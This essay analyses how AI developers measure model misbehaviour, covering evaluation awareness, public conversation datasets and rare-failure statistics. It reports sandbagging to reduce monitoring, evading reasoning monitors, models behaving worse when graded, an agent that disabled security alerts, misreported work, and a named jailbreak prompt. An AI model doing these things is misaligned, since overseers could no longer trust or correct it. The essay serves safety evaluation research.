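The 38.5-point difference between right and wrong guesses doesn't prove that the guesses caused the results. Some warnings may look more like injections because they appear in an odd place or come from an unknown sender. An agent would have reason to distrust those warnings even if it never considered whether it was being tested.

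Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent about the test. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation produced no significant change. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions. This is much better evidence than the difference between guesses, because the researchers rather than the warnings determined which objective the agent saw.

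It is still unclear why the statement raises success. An agent that reads "this evaluation measures whether you respect warnings" learns what the test measures, but it also gets a strong hint to respect warnings. The same hint might work just as well with no mention of a test. An evaluator could separate the two effects by adding a condition in which the user says that warnings matter but doesn't mention an evaluation. If success rose equally, clearer instructions would explain the increase, rather than awareness of the test's objective.

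The finding that merely mentioning an evaluation has no significant effect is weaker than it sounds, because the models already recognised most of the tests. Suppose that recognising a test lowers success by 20 points, and that a model recognises it in 75% of runs without being told. Telling the model can then affect only the other 25% of runs, so average success falls by 5 points. With 500 runs in each condition and success near 46%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the researchers could easily miss the effect. If the model also recognises some tests without saying so, the effect would be even smaller. Adding the statement to replayed production cases, where models seldom mention a test, would be more informative.

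A model can also behave worse under test for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked. The researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. This model had learned to behave badly whenever it could earn a good grade, whereas Hsu and Arnesen's models seem to have misunderstood what the grade was for. The Anthropic study shows that such behaviour is possible, but it does not show that released models behave this way.

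These results rule out correcting every score for evaluation awareness in the same way. A developer can't assume that a model behaves worse in real use than in the test, as people worried about deception tend to do, or that it behaves better by some fixed amount. For Hsu and Arnesen's models, the difference varied almost fourfold within a single test.

### Whether the test can still rank models

OpenAI is more optimistic in its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, which the company takes as a sign that the test still helps to compare models.

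That is plausible when models differ greatly, but less so when they differ little, because the gap between test and production rates varies from model to model. Suppose model A succeeds in 40% of test cases and model B in 60%. If A has the largest reported gap and B the smallest, their production rates are 77.4% and 70.2%, so A is better in production despite trailing by 20 points in the test. Among models with gaps in this range, only a test lead of more than 27.2 points, the difference between the largest and smallest gaps, rules out such a reversal.

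Six models also provide little evidence of a correlation. Their rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.83 for chance to produce one that high less than 5% of the time. And if the six include successive versions that improved at everything, the test might rank them in the same order as production but still be unable to separate two models of similar general ability, which is what a developer choosing between release candidates usually needs to do.

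OpenAI says it supplements fixed tests by observing models in training and real work, and by giving auditor agents large amounts of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. Observation can reveal failures that nobody designed a test for. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too.

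OpenAI notes that when it observes real use, safeguards that block an action also prevent it from learning what the agent would have done without them. Tasks and users change, which makes models hard to compare, so OpenAI also replays a fixed set of real conversations through different models. These replays allow comparison but bring back the problem of evaluation awareness. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, even when the task came from real use.

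### Building tests from real transcripts

Anthropic has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. The company's 2026 Risk Report describes scenarios that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Seeding differs from replaying because the evaluator can add to the real trace. With the log-clearing trace, for example, an evaluator could keep the repository, the failing build and the developer's vague request, and add the audit note. The scenario would keep the untidiness of real work and still present the choice that the evaluator wants to test. Few real traces contain such a note, so a replay of random conversations would seldom present that choice.

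As with a synthetic test, the failure rate does not measure how often the model fails in real use, because the evaluator decided where to put the note. The note is also the part of the scenario most likely to look planted. An evaluator could check this by giving a detector each scenario with and without the note. If the detector classified 5% of the scenarios as evaluations without the note and 60% with it, the real material around the note would not be enough to disguise the test.

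Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers its measures of evaluation awareness imperfect and thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company also raises the possibility that a model might underperform on purpose to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Such a model could score low on a dangerous-capability test despite having the capability.

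OpenAI says that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and expects that without a change of course future versions will always recognise tests. That prediction extrapolates from only two models. The system card also reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so if the signs of awareness later become rarer, it could mean only that the model has stopped writing them down. Comparing behaviour in tests and in production doesn't depend on what the model writes about being tested, and Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track this difference directly.

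## Public conversation data as a substitute for private logs

Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use requires production traces, and usually only the company that runs the model has them. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 million sessions of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot from a single month, but they published only aggregate figures and no logs, as Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs*. Laboratories also can't share users' conversations with one another, so they can't easily compare their models on private data.

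### What OpenAI's sample leaves out

OpenAI's own researchers use only part of the company's traffic. Williams and colleagues say their failure rates best represent the filtered traffic they studied. They give no rates for the traffic they excluded, so the effects in this table are informed guesses.

| Excluded traffic | How it may differ | Possible effect on an estimate for all traffic |
|---|---|---|
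| Users who opted out of data use | More concerned about privacy, perhaps because they discuss sensitive matters | Too low for failures in sensitive conversations |
| Temporary chats | Users may choose them for questions about health, sex or crime | Too low for disallowed content |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | More work tasks and company documents | Too low for false claims about finished work, too high for sexual content |
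| API | Developers write their own instructions and add or omit safeguards | Could go either way |
| Codex | Long sessions with many tool calls | Too low for failures that involve tools |
| Conversations with attached files | Requests to summarise or edit documents | Misses invented quotations and malicious instructions hidden in files |
| OpenAI employees | Staff may be testing the model | Leaving them out probably helps |

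Excluding a small share of conversations matters only if their failure rate is very different from that of the rest. Suppose temporary chats make up 5% of conversations and produce disallowed sexual content five times as often as the rest. The true rate is then 1.2 times the rate in the remaining traffic, so an estimate based on that traffic alone is about 17% too low.

Like flaws in the replay environment, these gaps matter less when an evaluator compares two models, because a bias that is the same for both cancels out. The comparison misleads when a change mainly affects the excluded traffic, for example when a new model handles ordinary chats better but invents more quotations from uploaded files. OpenAI excluded conversations with files because of technical limits in its processing, so it may be able to include them without asking users for further permission.

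### What de-identification costs

Before using the conversations, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information. Two public datasets show what this can involve. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses from the chats in *WildChat*. Baumann and colleagues cleaned the coding sessions in SWE-chat in a similar way and also removed credentials, such as the keys that give a program access to an online service.

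Removing these details can change both the model's answer and the grader's verdict. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the filter has deleted the address, the candidate model can't open the page. If the filter deletes a name from the user's message, a grader may judge that the model invented the person it mentions. OpenAI suspected this kind of problem when its replay for GPT-5.5 produced false alarms about fabricated facts.

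How a filter handles credentials matters most for coding agents. If an agent prints a secret key in a public log, a filter that deletes the key also removes the evidence of the leak unless it leaves a label in the key's place. Cutting the link between a user's conversations hides failures that develop over weeks, such as growing emotional reliance on a chatbot. WildChat partly preserves this link by including a scrambled version of each user's IP address, but people can share an address or change it.

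### WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao and colleagues collected them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm separately that their conversations could be published.

WildChat's users were an unusual group. About 53% of messages and replies were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% began with a request for creative writing or help with writing, and only 6.7% began with a coding request. Zhao and colleagues expected many users to come from the technology community and from the Reddit forums where people had shared the link, and suspected that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid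 on a site that required registration. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Most of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual.

A few users can also supply many of the hard cases. One prompt for removing a model's restrictions, called "Narotica", appears 3,903 times in WildChat but comes from 211 users. If each appearance is a separate conversation, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would include the prompt about 375 times. A candidate model that complies with the prompt would show a high rate of disallowed sexual content because of how about 200 people used WildChat.

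### How closely it predicts production

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 random WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model wrote a new final answer, and OpenAI compared the failure rates with those in its own production traffic. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

In 63.9% of comparisons, the replay also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of failure. That is significantly better than guessing, but an evaluator who chose between models this way would be wrong more than a third of the time.

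Chance accounts for some of the error. If a failure occurs 4 times per 100,000 responses, which is close to GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm, a representative sample of 100,000 would contain two or fewer failures about 24% of the time. OpenAI's private forecast for GPT-5.4 used about twice as many conversations. Outsiders could reduce this part of the error by replaying more of WildChat, but a larger sample would not make the conversations more recent or the users more typical.

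A forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 has an average error of about 1.8, which may be better than WildChat's 2.44. The comparison is rough because WildChat's figure covers three models. The 1.8 is a geometric mean, as the reported average of 1.75 appears to be, since OpenAI's published rates for GPT-5.4 also give 1.75 when averaged that way. This suggests that outsiders would often forecast a new model's failure rates better if the company published the old model's rates. WildChat remains more useful for finding new failures, which the old model's rates can't reveal. For example, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat replay at a rate similar to its rate in production.

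### Two sets of figures

Williams and colleagues' paper and Sheahan and Carroll's post about the same work report different error figures, partly because the paper's 2.44 covers all categories of failure, while the post's main average covers only misalignment, such as deceiving the user.

| Average error of WildChat forecasts | Paper | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
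| All categories | 2.44 | Not given |
| Misalignment, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Misalignment, grader doesn't see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Sheahan and Carroll say that some of their numbers may differ slightly from the paper's because they analysed additional models, but an increase from 2.5 to 3.6 is more than slight. If nothing else changed, the forecasts for o3 and GPT-5 must have been off by a factor of about five or six on average. The lower figures may therefore be too optimistic for models other than the three in the paper.

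The errors were much larger in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents: misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is probably not typical of the six, since 95% of all their forecasts were within a factor of about 11. A few forecasts close to zero for failures that were common in production could produce this average. But errors in these categories were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for small counts.

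WildChat does badly here because its conversations are mostly short exchanges without tools, which give a model few opportunities to misrepresent what a tool did. Even this test was relatively easy, because the production rates came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex. The study doesn't measure how far off forecasts based on WildChat would be for a coding agent.

### Grading without the model's reasoning

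OpenAI's graders can read a model's private reasoning, which outside evaluators usually can't. The researchers imitated an outsider's position by giving the graders only the final answer and the tool calls. The average error rose in both analyses, though in the paper the difference was not statistically significant.

Without the reasoning, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. If the post's averages are geometric means over its eight misalignment categories, this alone would raise the average from 3.6 to about 4.1, slightly more than the whole increase. Outsiders may therefore lose much accuracy in this category but little in most others. A confident answer looks the same whether the model was sure or had just reasoned that it was guessing. Stated evaluation awareness appears only in the reasoning, so outsiders can't grade it.

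Hiding the reasoning only partly reproduces an outsider's position, because OpenAI generated the WildChat answers with the same safety systems it uses in production. An outsider who calls a model through the API may get different instructions, tools and safeguards, and so different failure rates. Outsiders can replay WildChat, but they can't check the reported errors, because the production rates come from OpenAI's private data.

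### Comparing models from different laboratories

Because WildChat is public, anyone can run the same conversations through models from several companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four laboratories. They asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer contained any misaligned behaviour. They did not give it a list of failures because companies disagree about what a model should refuse.

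They compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses synthetic tests. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how such audits work. An auditing agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model facing shutdown, and tries to make the target model misbehave during a conversation. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment so far.

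Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some models' names from their release dates. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, because one test consists mostly of ordinary requests and the other is designed to provoke serious misconduct.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts or badly judged refusals. In that case, both tests measure general quality, and neither ranking provides much information about rare, severe failures.

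Suppose model A commits minor faults in 10% of conversations but never sabotages a task, while model B commits minor faults in 5% but sabotages a task in one audit out of 1,000. If every fault counts equally, B ranks above A on both tests, although A may be the safer choice. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by ranking the models again using only Petri's most severe failures. If WildChat results still predicted that ranking, that would support the first explanation.

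Progress over time may also explain some of the agreement. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025. Any two tests that give newer models better scores will agree closely on a mix of old and new models, even if they measure different things. Agreement between the tests on models released in the same month would be stronger evidence that they measure the same thing.

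The choice of judge is another weakness. GPT-5.4 wasn't told which model had written an answer, but it may give higher grades to answers that follow OpenAI's policies. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share this bias. The agreement with Anthropic's tool is more reassuring, since a strong bias toward OpenAI's models should have moved them up in only one of the rankings. A better check would be to have models from several companies, as well as human graders, grade the same answers.

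It is still unclear whether WildChat suits every company's models equally well. OpenAI has validated it only for its own models, and Williams and colleagues note that it may be especially predictive for them because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. Users of Claude or Gemini may ask for different things. Some models may have been trained on WildChat, which has been public since 2024.

### Newer data and traces from agents

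A later version of WildChat extends to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, used this version because the Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations in its main analysis had to stay private. The researchers kept only data from before September 2024, a cutoff just four months after the original collection ended, because the later months contained huge spikes in daily traffic, much of it apparently not real conversation.

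Public traces from coding agents are now plentiful, though each collection has its own gaps.

| Collection | Size | How sessions got in | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions | Developers' exported chat histories were in public GitHub repositories | Developers who don't publish their histories |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions | Developers installed a logging tool and published the logs | Personal details, credentials and images |
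| TraceLab | 4,265 conversations | 43 developers contributed local sessions | Prompts, tool inputs and the agent's output |
| AgentLogs | 363,624 tasks | GitHub displays the logs on public repositories | Private repositories and work on developers' own machines |

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* collected the SpecStory sessions by searching GitHub. TraceLab protects privacy best, but an evaluator can't use it to judge whether an agent obeyed a request, because the data no longer includes the request.

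SWE-chat may overrepresent successful sessions, since its logging tool links each saved session to a code change that the developer kept. The collected sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the average would be 51.2 if developers had abandoned 30% of all sessions without a record and each of those sessions scored zero.

Richards and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting sessions whatever their outcome and without asking developers to opt in. GitHub's rules allow people to collect public data, but some developers may not realise that anyone can read what they told the agent and what it did in response. The collection is also less varied than one might expect from its size. GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs, and a quarter of sessions have no record of which model was used.

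AgentLogs has an advantage over private logs for replay because each session began in a fresh, isolated environment with code from a public repository. Outsiders may therefore be able to rebuild the starting conditions and let a new model run real commands. They would first have to recover the right version of the code, since the dataset doesn't include the individual code changes.

Evaluators can also turn traces into a benchmark. *Trace2Eval* (2026) began with 20,000 anonymised traces from June and July 2026 and selected 129 tasks that roughly match the mix of work in real requests. SWE-bench, an older coding benchmark, concentrates more heavily on debugging. But *Trace2Eval*'s final selection also favoured tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones, so an agent's failure rate on them does not estimate how often it fails in use.

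OpenAI tested WildChat against private failure rates, but no developer has yet reported doing the same with any of these agent collections. A company could do so without releasing any conversations by applying the same graders to replayed public sessions and its own traffic, then publishing only the rates. GitHub is especially well placed because its agent works in both public and private repositories, so it could measure directly whether the agent fails more often in private ones.

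## Rare and severe failures

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably be missing from any sample small enough for an evaluator to grade, whether the conversations come from WildChat or from a company's own logs. But a service with a billion conversations a day would produce that failure about 100 times daily. If the failure is helping someone build a weapon, even one case may be unacceptable.

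### What an empty sample can show

Suppose an evaluator grades n randomly chosen responses and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

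p ≈ 3/n.

If an evaluator finds no failures in 200,000 responses, the failure rate is probably below 1.5 per 100,000, an estimate based on what statisticians call the rule of three. At a billion responses a day, that bound still allows up to 15,000 failures a day.

The same formula gives the chance that a sample contains at least one failure. Williams and colleagues use the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears in a sample of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. An evaluator who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it would need about 30 million conversations.

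The rule also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The 3/n bound is also too low when failures cluster. If 200,000 responses come from 20,000 users, and the failure depends on something about the user, the sample is closer to 20,000 independent observations than to 200,000.

### The detection threshold in OpenAI's study

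After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI's researchers audited about 700,000 production responses for new kinds of misalignment. They had calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit to find it almost certainly. They assumed that the audit would find every type of failure with at least ten cases in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. The threshold θ is the lowest rate that satisfies

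P(Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10) ≤ 0.005.

A failure with a rate of about 2.86 per 100,000 would produce 20 cases in the sample on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, but only if a single case were enough to reveal the problem in the audit.

The audit found no new type of failure, but it could have missed rarer ones. GPT-5.2, for example, produced extremist content about 0.9 times per 100,000 responses. A new failure that rare would have appeared about six times in the sample, so the audit could have missed it even if all the assumptions were true. The threshold applies to traffic after release. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 10 per 100,000 for the roughly 200,000 replayed responses that the researchers used to make forecasts.

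The result depends mostly on how reliably the audit is assumed to notice failures. If the audit has only a 70% chance of noticing a type with 20 cases, its chance of missing that type is about 30%, not 0.5%. The only evidence of its sensitivity is that it detected calculator hacking. A developer could test the audit by planting ten examples of an invented failure in a large sample and checking whether the audit reports it. If the developer repeated this with ten invented types and the audit found them all, the developer could conclude only that it finds at least 74% of such types (with 95% confidence).

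### Sampling the risky traffic more heavily

An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can find more of them without grading more responses. Suppose that 1% of traffic consists of risky requests, on which the model fails once in 1,000, and that it fails once in a million on everything else. The true failure rate is

0.01 × 1/1,000 + 0.99 × 1/1,000,000,

or about 1.1 per 100,000. A simple random sample of 100,000 responses would contain one failure on average, and a third of such samples would contain none. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. Here the evaluator takes 50,000 responses from each.

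| | Risky requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Responses sampled | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected failures in the sample | 50 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to the true rate, per 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The sample should contain about 50 failures in 100,000 responses, which is about 46 times the true rate. To correct this, the evaluator multiplies each stratum's failure rate by its share of traffic and adds the results. With 50 failures among the risky requests and none among the others, the estimate is 0.01 × 50/50,000 + 0, or 1.0 per 100,000. Over many samples, the estimates would average the true rate of 1.1. The standard error is 0.46 per 100,000, compared with 1.05 for a simple random sample of the same size.

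Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary requests. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 50,000 of them is compatible with a failure rate as high as 6 per 100,000, which is several times the overall estimate. Severe failures in ordinary requests could therefore go undetected even if the rate for risky requests is measured precisely.

The method can also do worse than simple random sampling if the evaluator oversamples the wrong stratum. Suppose the evaluator oversamples requests about weapons, but all the failures occur in long conversations about something else. If the overall failure rate is still 1.1 per 100,000, the 50,000 ordinary responses in the sample have a 57% chance of containing no failures, compared with 33% for a simple random sample of 100,000. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, but it would be zero more than half the time.

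Weighting also can't help with situations absent from the old traffic, such as payments when the new model is the first that can make them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They propose stratified sampling for future versions of their method but did not use it in their published forecasts.

### Rare answers to a single request

A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, because its output is partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with five small open models. They used 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests received a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% received at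 least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A language model judged the answers, and even a very accurate judge can get one of 10,000 answers wrong. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would appear to have received a harmful answer when none had. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is better than that, unless it makes more mistakes with other models' wording. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can affect their estimates.

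To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, they used importance sampling, which applies the idea of weighting to individual answers. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity so that it refused less often. They then sampled k answers xᵢ from the unsafe version and estimated the original model's failure rate as

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Here p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version would write answer xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 50 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write each of them. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the 50 add up to 0.05, and the original's estimated failure rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000.

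The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original might give, or the estimate will be too low. It also shouldn't differ too much from the original, because a few answers with enormous weights could then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues blended the two models, or switched to the original after the first few words, and searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

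Another model also reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Some rewordings changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. The chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tests one wording of a dangerous request may therefore learn little about the risk from other wordings.

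These estimates do not show how often models fail in use, because real traffic contains harmful requests in unknown proportions, along with many other requests. The study also tested two models on questions meant to invite flattery or invented facts, but ordinary questions produced those failures too rarely to test the method. A developer could apply the method to production prefixes and average the results to estimate prevalence. An outsider without access to a model's weights could not build the unsafe version.

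### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Even if an evaluator knows the risk of each tested request, users may send a more dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk of the worst request in a large deployment from a small test. They call the chance that a request produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

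ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If one request in n has a score above ψₙ, then for large n

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b.

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests. One request in 100,000 should then have a probability above 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, although the evaluator may never have seen the behaviour.

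Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model had written 100,000 requests for each substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

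The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes much less computation than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller test, which counted any answer containing a key ingredient or term, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

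A deployment can also be dangerous when no single request is. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure across all requests the aggregate risk:

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a given behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Forecasts of this aggregate risk from 1,000 test requests were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

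The extrapolation works only if the test and the deployment contain the same kinds of requests. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. A line fitted to ordinary requests would also miss a separate, very dangerous group of requests. If one user in 50,000 invents a private code for self-harm, as one of Ash's users did, a test of 1,000 conversations will probably include no such user.

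### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare inputs instead of rare answers. They fed random text from a defined source to very small language models that always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and estimated how often a model would choose a particular token. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to be useful.

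One approach was to search for inputs that produced a rare token and weight them by importance sampling. Another was to estimate the token's probability from the model's internal activity, without finding such an input. The best method of this kind split each recorded state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turned n recorded states into n² artificial ones, enough to estimate much smaller probabilities. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but both approaches beat random sampling.

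A search can miss a failure that is possible, so methods that estimate a failure's probability without finding an example remain useful. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

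The choice of method also depends on which errors are worse. Wu and Hilton penalised an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, but it is undefined when the estimate is zero. To handle zeros, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an evaluator in practice would not know the true probabilities. Their own scoring rule stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

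Another proposed estimator breaks a rare event into more common steps. An event that requires nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous one, has a probability of one in a billion, but an evaluator can estimate each step from a modest sample. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this estimator beat the recombination method on two of three model sizes and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes might prefer that bias, or add a safety margin to the less biased estimate.

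These experiments differ greatly from production safety tests. The models had at most four layers, the event was a single token, and Wu and Hilton's inputs were independently drawn tokens. A harmful sequence of actions by a coding agent involves many decisions, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of requests that might lead to it.

### What a synthetic stress test can establish

An evaluator can create a dangerous situation rather than wait for one to appear in production traces. Suppose a synthetic test gives a coding agent a full disk, administrator rights and the only backup of a hospital's records, with no one available to answer questions. If the agent deletes the backup in 30 of 100 runs, the evaluator has shown that the failure recurs under these conditions. One reproducible case is enough to refute a claim that the agent never deletes irreplaceable data.

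A 30% failure rate in a test scenario measures how often the model fails when the situation arises, but not how often the situation arises in use. The same result is consistent with 3 failures per 100,000 sessions if the situation arises in one session in 10,000, and with 3 per billion if it arises in one in 100 million. Running the scenario another 10,000 times would make the 30% estimate more precise but wouldn't show how common the situation is.

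Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding failures can yield a probability if the evaluator can calculate the importance sampling weights. For a synthetic scenario, those weights depend on how likely users are to create it and how likely the test's author was to write it, and both are usually unknown. Production traces can sometimes provide an upper bound instead. If a company searches 30 million random sessions with a reliable script and finds none with an irreplaceable backup on a full disk, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10 million on the frequency of that situation. If the agent fails in 30% of such sessions, the situation would add fewer than about 3 failures per 100 million sessions, as long as users and the agent's permissions stay the same.

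Past traffic is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it, as happened with the "Narotica" prompt in WildChat. A stress test can reveal such a weakness before anyone exploits it. It can also cover a new capability, such as making payments, that does not appear in past conversations.

Finding no failures proves less than finding one. An evaluator who runs one scenario 300 times without a failure can conclude that the failure rate in that scenario is probably below 1%, provided the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test. This conclusion doesn't extend to scenarios the evaluator didn't try. Jones and colleagues warn that evaluators who search for failures can look in the wrong place, and can also find failures too rare to occur in practice.

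A developer may not need to know how common a severe failure is before acting on it. If an agent can delete the only backup, the developer can remove that permission and rerun the same scenario to check that the safeguard works. A random sample of traffic would be a poor check because it might not contain any attempts to delete the backup.
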